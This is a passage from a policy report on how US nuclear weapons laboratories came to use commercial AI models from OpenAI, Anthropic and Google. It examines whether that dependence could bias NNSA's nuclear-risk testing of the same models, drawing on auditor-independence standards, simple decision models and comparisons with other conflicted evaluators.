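The weapons laboratories began using commercial AI models at about the time NNSA began testing one. In May 2024, a month after NNSA reportedly started testing Claude, Sandia gave its employees a chatbot called SandiaAI Chat for sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) called this a first for the nuclear weapons complex and filed the news under "ChatGPT", so the chatbot probably used an OpenAI model. By the end of August 2025, OpenAI's models were running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, and Livermore was extending Claude to its whole staff.

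### From the OpenAI agreement to a classified supercomputer

OpenAI announced an agreement with the national laboratories on 30 January 2025, ten days after President Trump took office. It made the announcement at a Washington meeting with members of Congress and administration representatives, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another o-series model on Venado at Los Alamos. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the machine.

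Venado dates from 2024. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it around 2,560 Nvidia chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, so the computer can run both physics simulations and language models. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) described Venado as a machine for fields such as materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics. It did not mention that Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to move the computer to a classified network. The laboratory announced that plan the same day and said the installation was for national security research.

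In May 2025, OpenAI's representatives came to Los Alamos under armed guard, carrying the weights of o3, the successor to o1, in locked metal briefcases. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers. Anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without contacting the developer. Los Alamos runs o3 on a closed system with no internet connection, and staff question it from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT.

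The delivery also solved the problem of moving a company's model securely into a government facility, which Memorandum 25 had assigned to DOE's testers. OpenAI and Los Alamos installed the model for scientists to use. The same installation would suit a nuclear-risk evaluation, but neither organization has announced one.

At first, researchers used the model for many kinds of science. By August 2025 the laboratory had moved Venado to the classified network, which opened the machine to weapons research and cut off some unclassified projects. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running there and that Venado would now be used to study plutonium aging, safeguards against biological threats, and other national security problems. Plutonium aging matters to the stockpile because the plutonium in a warhead slowly damages itself as it decays.

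Demand for the models was immediate, and Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Vox he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". In late 2026, a year into the partnership, the laboratory reported that use of the models on Venado had increased.

### Review, price and what OpenAI gets in return

OpenAI treated nuclear work as a special case in its January 2025 statement. It described the laboratories' nuclear programme as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons around the world, and called the use of its models in this work "highly consequential". The company promised to support the work with "careful and selective review of use cases" and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety.

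OpenAI did not say who would carry out the review, what standards they would apply, or whether they could refuse a use that the laboratory wanted. A clearance alone would not let an OpenAI researcher see how weapons scientists use the model, because access to restricted data also requires a need to know. Once the weights are on a closed government computer, the company relies on the laboratory to tell it how people use them. The promise may have shaped which projects began, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI can limit what happens on Venado now.

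OpenAI's statement in January also described the nuclear work as narrower than it was. Preventing war and securing materials sounds like NNSA's nonproliferation programme, but the work also covers plutonium aging, which is part of maintaining the arsenal. A reader of the statement would not have expected weapons designers to be among the users by August, though OpenAI could reply that a reliable deterrent reduces the risk of war, which is how the laboratories see their own mission.

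In the same statement, OpenAI said that the partnership built on earlier work in which it and Los Alamos had assessed whether advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. It expected the new agreement to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) again described biology evaluations with Los Alamos, which study how scientists at the laboratory bench can safely use models that handle images as well as text. OpenAI did not report any equivalent nuclear evaluations, so the wider collaboration may have stayed secret or never started.

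Almost nothing is public about the terms of the OpenAI agreement. OpenAI, Los Alamos and NNSA announced it without giving a price, duration or contract type. The government owns Venado and presumably pays to run it, but OpenAI may have licensed the model at full price, at a discount or for nothing. A 2025 law gave DOE $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models", according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The analysis does not connect that money to the OpenAI agreement.

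The laboratories are customers that can also help developers improve their models. CSIS points out that developers are running short of high-quality training data, while the laboratories hold decades of scientific records and can generate new data by simulation. No one has suggested that OpenAI may take away classified data on Venado, but laboratory scientists already help to improve the models openly. In a "jam session", more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried OpenAI's models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback, which the company said would inform its future systems.

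In March 2025, Jason Pruet, then head of the AI office at Los Alamos, said the laboratory accepted this dependence because companies were so far ahead, and investing so heavily, that partnership with them was "the only possible path" (Dickman 2025, *Q&A with Jason Pruet*). He said OpenAI's new reasoning models made him feel "like we're behind".

### Claude at Livermore

Livermore's largest known deployment uses a different supplier, Anthropic. On 9 July 2025, the company's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise use* announced that the laboratory would extend Claude from a pilot to its entire workforce of about 10,000 people. About 3,200 of them had already tried Claude at an event in March. Claude for Enterprise is a commercial product with added controls over who can see what and a log of how people use it.

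Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence first among the research fields the expansion would help, ahead of energy and materials science. It also mentioned analyzing "nuclear simulations" but gave no example of a weapons task. The more specific uses it described were mostly civilian or defensive, such as fusion research, 3D printing, computational biology and emergency response. In emergency response, Claude helps staff analyze data at a Livermore centre that predicts how radioactive, chemical or biological material will spread through the air after an accident or attack.

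It is unclear how close Claude came to classified work at Livermore. Anthropic wrote that teams could share insights across projects "potentially spanning classified and unclassified" work, which could describe a plan, a product capability or only a hope. Unlike Los Alamos, Livermore did not announce that it had installed a developer's model on a classified computer. NNSA had put Claude in a Top Secret cloud for its own tests, but Livermore's weapons designers would not automatically have had access to it.

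The two roles overlapped in time. Anthropic announced the Livermore expansion six weeks before it and NNSA announced their classifier for nuclear conversations. That December, when it joined the Genesis Mission, Anthropic named both as past projects with DOE. In early 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, which put the Livermore deployment in doubt.

### The Genesis Mission's memoranda and consortium

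OpenAI and Anthropic first made separate agreements with particular laboratories. Through the Genesis Mission, they and other developers then signed agreements with DOE itself. On 18 December 2025, officials announced at a White House meeting that 24 organizations had signed memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with DOE. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, and the data analysis company Palantir, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025).

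An MOU is a statement of intent to cooperate, not a contract for services. OpenAI described its MOU as a framework for sharing information and coordinating, and said later agreements would set out particular projects. Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" but was similarly tentative, writing that it "seeks to provide" DOE's researchers with Claude and a team of engineers, who could build AI agents and connect the model to scientific instruments. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, nonetheless called the 24 memoranda "new research partnerships".

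DOE said each signatory had either answered one of its requests for information or already had a project with the department or its laboratories. It also said anything they made for the Mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one company's technology. If DOE holds to that, a laboratory could more easily replace one developer's model with another's, though this would not help much if an adverse finding applied to every frontier model.

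On 9 February 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) added a standing body, the Genesis Mission Consortium. RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, administers it through a DOE intermediary called TechWerx. The consortium introduces companies to laboratories and runs working groups, including one on developing and validating AI models. It also helps members respond jointly to DOE funding opportunities (DOE, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2026). Companies can therefore use the consortium both to contribute to the Mission and to compete for its funding.

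Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026), a set of slides from May, lists computing power, technical expertise, other in-kind support and "AI tokens" as contributions expected from members. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Developers charge by the number processed, so contributing tokens means giving free use of a model. The slides also show that the national laboratories lead the Mission's main teams, including the one that delivers AI models and the one that manages partnerships with companies.

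By July the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations. The weapons laboratories are therefore in the same consortium as the developers whose models NNSA might have to judge.

### What the developers promised in July 2026

At a Genesis summit on 22 July 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from the consortium's members. These included computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. The department did not break the total down by company or explain how it had valued the non-cash contributions. Usage worth $1 million at list price may cost a developer much less to supply.

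This private support is separate from the more than $5 billion in federal commitments announced in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The federal money comes from over 15 agencies, many of which have nothing to do with weapons.

OpenAI published the most detailed list of its own contributions, in OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026):

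- $4 million of access to Codex, its coding agent, for about 2,000 Genesis researchers at national laboratories and universities
- $3 million of API support for two large scientific campaigns (an API lets researchers' own software call the model)
- up to $10 million of API usage for $2.5 million spent
- early access to selected models and features for "trusted national-laboratory leaders"
- access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, for selected laboratory researchers
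- wider access to advanced cyber capabilities for selected laboratory staff who work on defence

The Codex offer comes to about $2,000 for each researcher. The API offer is a 75% discount worth at most $7.5 million. Including the two outright gifts, OpenAI's priced support is worth up to $14.5 million at list prices, or under 2% of DOE's total.

OpenAI intended one of the two campaigns to look for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. The other, an "Atlas of the Machine-Accessible Frontier", would map the scientific problems that AI can already help solve with existing knowledge. Neither is a weapons project, although OpenAI listed national security among the possible benefits of better superconductors.

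The offer of early access comes closest to the testing role, because testers also want to see a model before its release. OpenAI says it is offering this access so that laboratory leaders can prepare the "workflows, evaluations, and infrastructure" they need to use the models well. Here, "evaluations" most likely means checks of how well a model does scientific work. Laboratory leaders could pass what they learn to NNSA's testers, but OpenAI did not mention this, and it offers the access to people whose job is to get the models into use.

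Google made a larger commitment, pledging $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits in *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026). Researchers who win Genesis awards get access to Google's specialized scientific systems, including AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaEvolve, which uses the Gemini model to design algorithms. Tens of thousands of people across the national laboratories, including management and operations staff as well as scientists, will also get a year's access to Gemini for Government, Google's general assistant for public agencies.

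Google's examples of this work come from civilian laboratories. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies, researchers who used Gemini to help run a microscope cut its calibration time from more than 90 minutes to about 13. Google had already opened an early access programme for its scientific tools to all 17 national laboratories, including the three that design weapons, but it did not describe any use in weapons work.

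Neither Anthropic nor xAI appears to have published a comparable sum. Anthropic's known offer, from December 2025, gives no dollar figure. xAI signed an MOU, and the Department of Energy (DOE) lists it as a Genesis collaborator, but what it supplies to the laboratories is not public. If DOE's total includes the commitments from OpenAI and Google, they make up only about 7% of it. Most of the rest presumably comes from other members, such as the cloud and hardware companies.

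### Where open science ends and weapons work begins

Much of the Genesis Mission has no direct connection with weapons. The White House announcement lists 18 national challenges, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid and old data from space telescopes. The weapons laboratories also do a good deal of this civilian research. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 Genesis projects on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

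NNSA is involved in three of the 18 challenges. With the Department of War, it is to use simulation and AI agents to "compress the design, testing, and certification" of components for conventional and nuclear weapons. It will also automate the testing of new materials for the nuclear arsenal. The third challenge is nuclear forensics, the tracing of nuclear material or debris from an explosion back to its source, which is closer to counterterrorism than to warhead design.

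The weapons challenge fits NNSA's December 2025 request for information from industry, which listed faster weapons development as one aim. Companies had until 23 January 2026 to reply. A request for information surveys the market and commits no one to buy anything, so it is evidence of what NNSA wanted rather than what it had. Seven months later, the White House had named faster weapons design as a national goal, to be achieved with AI agents.

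The laboratories separate the two kinds of work mainly by computer network. Los Alamos lost a machine for open research when Venado moved to the classified network, which is one reason it is getting two new computers. Mission will serve the weapons programme and Vision unclassified science. According to NNSA (2026), Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both on the same Nvidia platform.

Separate networks protect secrets, but OpenAI supplies users on both, providing models to weapons scientists on Venado and coding tools to civilian researchers under Genesis. Los Alamos therefore depends on the company for both weapons work and civilian work, such as a biologist's use of Codex. The boundary between the networks also does not show how much of the benefit goes to weapons, because a method developed in open materials science can later help someone design a warhead component.

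### Aires Tide

NNSA's most concrete public example of AI in its weapons complex is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it announced in June 2026. The three weapons laboratories developed it with the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes non-nuclear warhead parts. In May, staff dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over an Army test range in Utah. NNSA called both flights successful and described the vehicle as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform.

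According to NNSA, Aires Tide cost a fifteenth as much as a traditionally manufactured product and took a seventh of the time. NNSA gave no dollar figures or schedule and did not describe the older project or method it used for comparison. A proof of concept can also skip much of the qualification that a stockpile part needs, so the ratios might not hold for a real weapon.

AI was only one of three technologies used in Aires Tide, along with supercomputing and additive manufacturing, which builds parts in layers from a digital design. Printing a complex part in one piece can save a great deal of time and money without a language model. NNSA used the supercomputers Venado and El Capitan in the design but did not name an AI model or explain what AI contributed. OpenAI's models run on Venado, so engineers may have used them, but they may also have used the machine only for simulations. Aires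 Tide shows how strongly NNSA wants to associate AI with faster weapons work, but it provides very little evidence of how useful any developer's model was.

### How officials describe their use of AI

Officials have been more willing to discuss categories of work than particular results. In August 2025, Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, said the agency was using its computers and AI to analyze data from diagnostic instruments, plan experiments and run its facilities better. Almost any large laboratory could use AI for these tasks. Robbins did not say which of them involved OpenAI's models.

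Keating, who interviewed people at Los Alamos, reports that the records of more than 1,000 past US nuclear tests now serve as training data for AI that helps the laboratory check the arsenal. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could also be used on classified data to look for a high explosive that is less likely to go off in an accident, or for ways to make weapon components cheaper, easier and safer to produce. These possibilities would involve changing the weapons themselves, which is a larger task than checking that the old ones still work.

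Others described how AI helps with ordinary research. Earl Lawrence, the AI office's chief scientist, was keen to connect AI with the laboratory's experimental facilities. Several colleagues use AI to suggest new compounds or materials for testing. Grider hoped AI would let the laboratory "get out of the code business". Keating did not see any of this on the classified system because officials would not let a reporter query the model. The article discloses that Vox Media has a partnership with OpenAI and states that its reporting is independent.

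CSIS reports that Sandia is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control, the system through which leaders would order the use of nuclear weapons. It also reports that Livermore's global security staff use advanced computing to track the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS does not say whether either laboratory uses a commercial frontier model for this work, and they may well rely on their own specialized AI.

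Los Alamos also wants funding to build its own models. In August 2026 it published a one-page summary, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, which lists its government affairs adviser as the contact. The summary describes what the laboratory could do with "sustained investment". It would use its data, including results from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class AI models" for defence and research, and it would use AI to speed up every phase of weapons design, experiment and production. The same initiative would evaluate the reliability, safety and security of AI.

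### Supply and testing by developer

NNSA's tests of Anthropic's Claude are the only nuclear-risk evaluation of a named developer's models that both the agency and the developer have confirmed in detail. NNSA may have tested other developers' models without naming them, since its budget plans referred to red-teaming a wide range of commercial and open models. In the public record, the best-documented use of a model on a classified weapons computer involves OpenAI's models rather than Anthropic's.

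| Developer | What it supplies | Where | Known terms | Known testing by NNSA or the weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasoning models, including o3; Codex, API usage and early access under Genesis | Classified Venado, shared by all three weapons laboratories; Genesis researchers at national laboratories and universities | Venado: price and duration not public. Genesis: $7 million of free access, plus up to $10 million of usage for $2.5 million | Los Alamos assessed o1's reasoning and worked with OpenAI on biological risk; no nuclear-risk evaluation announced |
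| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise; an offer of Claude and engineers under Genesis | Livermore, for about 10,000 staff from July 2025; in doubt since early 2026 | Livermore: price not public. Genesis: MOU, with no sum published | NNSA tested successive Claude models for nuclear risk from 2024 and helped build the classifier; results secret |
| Google | Gemini for Government, scientific AI systems and cloud credits | Tens of thousands of users across the national laboratories; Genesis award winners | $40 million commitment; Gemini access for one year | None announced |
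| xAI | Not public | Not public | Genesis MOU | None announced |

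## How using a model could distort the judging of it

No nuclear-risk evaluation is publicly known to have come out wrong because the tester also used the model. This is weak reassurance, because the findings are secret. Outsiders can examine only the testers' incentives and could not tell a softened finding from an honest one. The known overlap between testing and use is also narrow, limited to NNSA's tests of Claude while Livermore was adopting it.

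Auditors have long faced such incentives, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes standards that list threats to their independence. The standards do not bind laboratory scientists who test AI models, but many of the situations are similar. GAO distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance, which an auditor loses if a reasonable and informed outsider would doubt the auditor's objectivity. An honest tester can therefore be independent in mind but not in appearance.

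### Access to the next model

A laboratory that uses a developer's models will want access to the next one, preferably early. According to earlier work reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that because developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, outside assessors may feel unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would jeopardize future access.

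The weapons laboratories have more to lose than an ordinary testing firm because they also need the models for research. "We find ourselves not in a leadership role here," Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox. OpenAI could not easily remove o3 from a closed government computer, but models become outdated quickly and only OpenAI can supply a successor. Laboratory leaders could also lose the early access that OpenAI offered in July 2026.

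The laboratories, however, have more bargaining power with developers than a small nonprofit evaluator does. A developer that punished NNSA for an unwelcome finding would offend a large customer and lose the only tester that can check its models against real weapons information.

A laboratory's dependence on access to a developer's models could affect whether it tests a model at all, whether it insists on a version without safeguards, and how urgently it writes up a borderline result. Test dates and report drafts would provide evidence of this, for example if a test were repeatedly postponed until after the model's release, or if a report became milder each time the developer commented on it. NNSA presumably has these records, but the public does not.

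### Free and discounted service

GAO treats gifts and preferential treatment from an audited organization as a threat to independence unless their value is trivial. The developers' contributions to the Genesis Mission are large for a research team but tiny for the weapons complex. The priced parts of OpenAI's offer are worth at most $14.5 million in total, less than 0.05 percent of NNSA's budget request for 2027, so a laboratory director would be very unlikely to change a finding to keep them.

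Free service is more likely to influence testers through habit. A team with free credits builds software and working methods around one model, and when the credits run out it must pay the full price or rebuild. Switching can cost much more than the credits were worth. A tester who knows this may unintentionally weigh the disruption when deciding whether a result is serious enough to report.

Financial influence is the easiest kind to document because it leaves invoices and credit records. Some researchers disclose such details without being asked. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven business AI systems by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, states that the company paid the full $245.99 for running the models and that no supplier provided credits, discounts, free use or early access. NNSA is not known to have made a similar statement about its work on Claude.

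### A sponsor that wants adoption

GAO holds that reporting to the managers of the work under audit can in itself threaten an auditor's independence. NNSA's administrator oversees both the programme that tests models for nuclear risk and the weapons programme that uses them. The administrator answers to the Secretary of Energy, who is responsible for the success of the Genesis Mission. Moving the testers to another office of the same agency may not remove the threat, because GAO treats units under common control as one organization when assessing independence.

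The pressure to adopt AI comes from several levels. According to CSIS, Washington has "formalized a push" for the national laboratories to collaborate with frontier AI companies. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Genesis is supposed to double scientific productivity within a decade, and that its head, Darío Gil, has had to rebut reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Scientific American reports that DOE's list of 26 Genesis challenges is longer than the White House's, and that seven of the 26 focus on nuclear weapons and national security.

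Weapons work provides most of the laboratories' funding. The campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs puts its share of Livermore's requested 2027 budget at about 89%. Bracken's *Nuclear weapons risk analysis, procurement and more* reports that Mark Pettit, Livermore's principal deputy chief information officer, has said he has to temper himself "in the hype around AI" as the laboratory goes "all in". The remark suggests that at least one official sees the danger of being too enthusiastic about AI.

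A sponsor can influence a finding without ordering anyone to change it, by underfunding the testing programme or setting a deadline that falls before the hardest tests are finished. GAO counts unreasonable limits on time and resources as undue influence, along with the power to overrule an auditor's conclusions. Such pressure would affect how much testers examine, where they set the threshold for concern, and who sees the result. It would show up in budgets and schedules, and perhaps in a tester's written objection.

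The pressure could also push testers toward a harsh finding. After President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, DOE began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology, an NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor. A tester might then have guessed that bad news about Claude would be welcome. No public evidence suggests that anyone acted on such a guess.

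### People who work with both sides

Senior officials have moved from the weapons complex to roles with the developers. Jill Hruby led NNSA from 2021 to 2025, when it began testing Claude. Before that she spent 34 years at Sandia and retired as its director, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jill Hruby joins the Science and Security Board* (2025). In August 2025 she and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, another former NNSA administrator, joined a new national security advisory council at Anthropic, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Anthropic Launches National Security & Public Sector Advisory Council*.

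Anthropic (2025) announced the council six days after it and NNSA announced their classifier. The company wanted the members to help find "high-impact applications" of AI and build partnerships with public bodies, so their task has more to do with using models than with testing them.

Jason Pruet, who had defended the partnership with AI companies as head of the AI office at Los Alamos, joined OpenAI in 2025 to work on a team that supports the company's goal of making AI benefit humanity, according to a profile titled *Jason Pruet*. There is no public evidence that Pruet, Hruby or Gordon-Hagerty influenced an evaluation, or discussed a position with a developer while able to influence evaluations.

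The same career path is open to less senior scientists. In October 2026 Google DeepMind was advertising for nuclear experts to evaluate its models, at a salary of about $174,000 to $252,000 plus a 15% bonus, according to *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026). Candidates needed experience working with a US government laboratory and familiarity with policy on subjects such as stockpile maintenance or nonproliferation. A laboratory scientist who tests Gemini may therefore be judging the product of a future employer. GAO lists job negotiations with an audited organization among its examples of self-interest.

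Some people work with both sides without changing jobs, including OpenAI's cleared safety advisers and the laboratory scientists who give the company feedback. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they become close to a developer's staff or depend on it for future work. Personal choices are most at risk, such as how bluntly to word a criticism or whether to keep arguing with an engineer one likes. Friendship is harder for an employer to track than job talks, which have dates it can record.

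A ban on such movement would have a drawback. DeepMind's new staff are to design tests that are "demonstrably unclassified", and people who have worked with the laboratories are more likely to know which open scientific problems resemble weapons problems.

### Judging a safeguard one helped to build

An auditor who designs a system and then reports on how well it works faces what GAO calls a self-review threat. NNSA is in a similar position with Claude's nuclear classifier, which it helped build and then validated on test cases based on its own prompts. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* calls these test cases "a robust evaluation set".

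*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop on AI risk thought it obvious that one organization should not provide services to developers and later audit them. NNSA is not known to have charged Anthropic for its help, so it may have had no financial motive, but people who build a filter may judge it too favorably because they are proud of it.

The problem will matter most when NNSA next judges a Claude model. Its testers would have to decide how far to trust the classifier to keep dangerous answers from reaching users. The classifier's builders might treat a dangerous conversation it missed as an exception, where an outsider would see a flaw. The clearest sign of this bias would be a gap between the classifier's error rates on NNSA's own prompts and on prompts from an independent group. No one is known to have published an error rate for independent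 prompts.

### Habits that narrow a test

Regular users learn what a model does well and stop asking it about the rest. A physicist who found last year's model hopeless at some calculation may never try it on the new one. A weapons designer may also take for granted steps that would hold up a novice for months, and so fail to check whether the model helps with them. When these users test a model, such habits would affect which attempts they make to draw out dangerous help. The effect would be visible in the transcripts as long runs of similar questions and few retries of tasks that had failed before.

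Lab staff's attitudes toward AI risk may also affect how they judge a model. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the AI office at Los Alamos, told Vox that he had never talked with colleagues about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Alex Scheinker, a physicist there, called AI "just more math". These remarks are weak evidence of how either man would judge nuclear misuse, since a scientist can take that risk very seriously while dismissing the idea that AI will destroy humanity.

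Little research addresses the subject directly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for studies of how mental habits, conflicts of interest and working conditions affect people who evaluate AI, and suggests building on research into auditors. According to the paper, financial conflicts can be managed through disclosure and withdrawal from the case, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify.

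### How an interest changes the threshold

A simple model shows how the laboratory's own interest could alter a finding. The model is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real laboratory. Suppose that a tester must either flag an AI model as dangerous or pass it, and that:

- p is the probability, on the evidence so far, that the model is dangerous
- M is the cost of missing a real danger
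- F is the cost of a false alarm
- D is what the laboratory itself loses by flagging the model, whether or not the danger is real

The tester flags the model when the expected cost of passing it is greater than the expected cost of flagging it:

p × M > (1 − p) × F + D

Moving the terms that contain p to the left gives p × (F + M) > F + D. The tester therefore flags the model when p is greater than (F + D) / (F + M).

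D is zero for a disinterested tester. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so that F = 1 and M = 9, the threshold is 1/10. If the laboratory also loses 1 by flagging, so that D = 1, the threshold rises to 2/10.

If a model has a 15% probability of being dangerous, the expected loss is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 from passing it and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 from flagging it, so a disinterested tester flags it. For a tester with D = 1, the expected loss from flagging rises to 1.85, so that tester passes the same model on the same evidence.

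| D, the laboratory's own loss from flagging | Threshold, if F = 1 and M = 9 | Decision when p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (it gains) | 0.05 | Flag |
| 0 | 0.10 | Flag |
| 1 | 0.20 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.50 | Pass |

A nuclear explosion would do far more harm than nine false alarms. With M = 99, the threshold is 0.01 for the disinterested tester and 0.02 for a laboratory with D = 1. The laboratory's interest still doubles the threshold, but it now changes the decision only for models whose probability of danger is between 0.01 and 0.02.

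D may also be smaller than it first appears. If NNSA found that the public version of a model could help a bomb maker, cleared scientists could go on using a closed copy at Los Alamos. They might even value it more, since skill in weapons physics is also useful to weapons designers. The laboratory would lose mainly if the developer responded by delaying its next release or training nuclear knowledge out of future models, which would give the weapons programme a later or weaker tool.

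D can be negative, because alarming findings may bring money for testing. In its August 2026 appeal for AI investment, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) also offered to help "shield from the harm of AI by adversaries". Evidence that commercial models are dangerous would strengthen that part of the appeal. With D = −0.5, the threshold falls to 0.05, and the tester flags a model that has a 7% probability of being dangerous, which a disinterested tester would pass. If the developer then blocked legitimate questions from students and reactor engineers, they would suffer much of the harm.

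Within one laboratory, the team that tests models may benefit from an alarming result, while the team that runs them on a supercomputer may be harmed by it. Which team's interest prevails depends largely on who approves the report.

### How reduced effort hides a danger

In the threshold model, the tester has already gathered the evidence. An interest can also affect how hard the tester looks for evidence, even if the tester is honest. Suppose an AI model can give dangerous help and each independent probe has a 2% chance of revealing this. The chance that at least one of n probes reveals it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

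With 100 probes, the tester has about a 13% chance of missing the danger. With 50, the chance is about 36%, nearly three times as high. A tester who stops at 50 because the model seems safe and a colleague needs the computer can still truthfully report that no probe succeeded.

Narrow testing habits have a similar effect. If a tester's 100 probes are 20 ideas, each tried in five nearly identical ways, they may be little more effective than 20 independent probes, which would find the danger only about 33% of the time. A reader who saw only the total number of probes would think the test had been thorough.

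### Why a user might still be the better tester

Another point in the laboratories' favor is that experience with a model can make up for less effort in testing it. If that experience raises a tester's success rate from 2% to 4% per probe, 50 probes find the danger about 87% of the time, as often as 100 probes by a less experienced tester.

Some evidence suggests that using models teaches this kind of skill. After scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying out AI models, one participant told Los Alamos National Laboratory that he had "a much better grasp of the abilities and limitations" of language models. This is one person's impression, and he was testing the models' value for science. A tester of nuclear risk also has to get past refusals, which a scientist with an ordinary research question seldom meets.

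If the argument is right, the same people should both use models and test them, but they do not need to work for a laboratory that depends on the model under test. The participant at Los Alamos felt the benefit after a single day, and much of what a tester learns from one developer's models probably applies to another's.

The weapons laboratories' scarce expertise is a stronger reason to keep them involved. Wendin Smith, then NNSA's head of counterterrorism, told Axios in 2024 that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". DeepMind has sought people with government laboratory experience, which suggests that the developers agree. It wants its experts to use open scientific problems as stand-ins for weapons problems, but such tests cannot show whether a model's answer matches a secret design.

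For the hardest questions, the work needs people from the same laboratories, but the designer who judges a transcript can be someone whose own project does not rely on the model. Such people may become harder to find. Livermore planned to give Claude to its whole staff, and all three laboratories share Venado, so borrowing a designer from another laboratory would not avoid a common dependence on OpenAI.

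Supporters can also point out that the laboratories specialize in nuclear danger. Their scientists know what a weapon does, and the laboratories' reputation would suffer badly if they passed an AI model that later helped someone build one. In the decision model, they therefore have a strong reason to give M a high value.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for using federally funded research centers to assess models' hacking abilities. It says these centers have no stake in the result because their sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers for funding. The weapons laboratories have the same legal status, but they now rely on developers for models, which gives them a different stake in the result. The article also objects to letting the National Security Agency both set the standard for a model and decide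 whether the model meets it, because no qualified outsider could catch an error. NNSA appears to have both roles for nuclear risk.

The laboratories' mission also includes building and maintaining weapons, for which NNSA requested about eleven times as much money in 2027 as for nonproliferation. The motive to prevent misuse is probably strongest in the counterterrorism and nonproliferation offices. This argument therefore requires only that the testers belong to the same agency, and it would apply equally to testers with no connection to a weapons project.

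Finally, a test that uses restricted data needs a secure computer and people cleared to see the results. That is a good reason to keep the test under DOE's authority, but the test does not have to run on the computer that weapons scientists use for their work. NNSA tested Claude in a Top Secret cloud instead. If testers used Venado to test OpenAI's models, they would share the machine, and compete for time on it, with the people who most want the models to pass.

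## Evidence from other evaluators that depend on what they judge

The laboratories' findings about AI models are secret, so the best evidence on whether a stake in a product changes how people judge it comes from other fields. Researchers ran an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. There are also three historical cases: the Atomic Energy Commission regulated the reactors it promoted, the weapons laboratories assess their own warheads every year, and Boeing employees helped certify the company's aircraft. Only the Gujarat study had a comparison group. Historians and investigators studied the Atomic Energy Commission and Boeing because something had gone wrong, so those two cases show how a conflict of interest can do harm but are little help in estimating how often it does.

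### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the usual cost of taking and analyzing the samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

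Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they put a randomly chosen half under new rules for two years:
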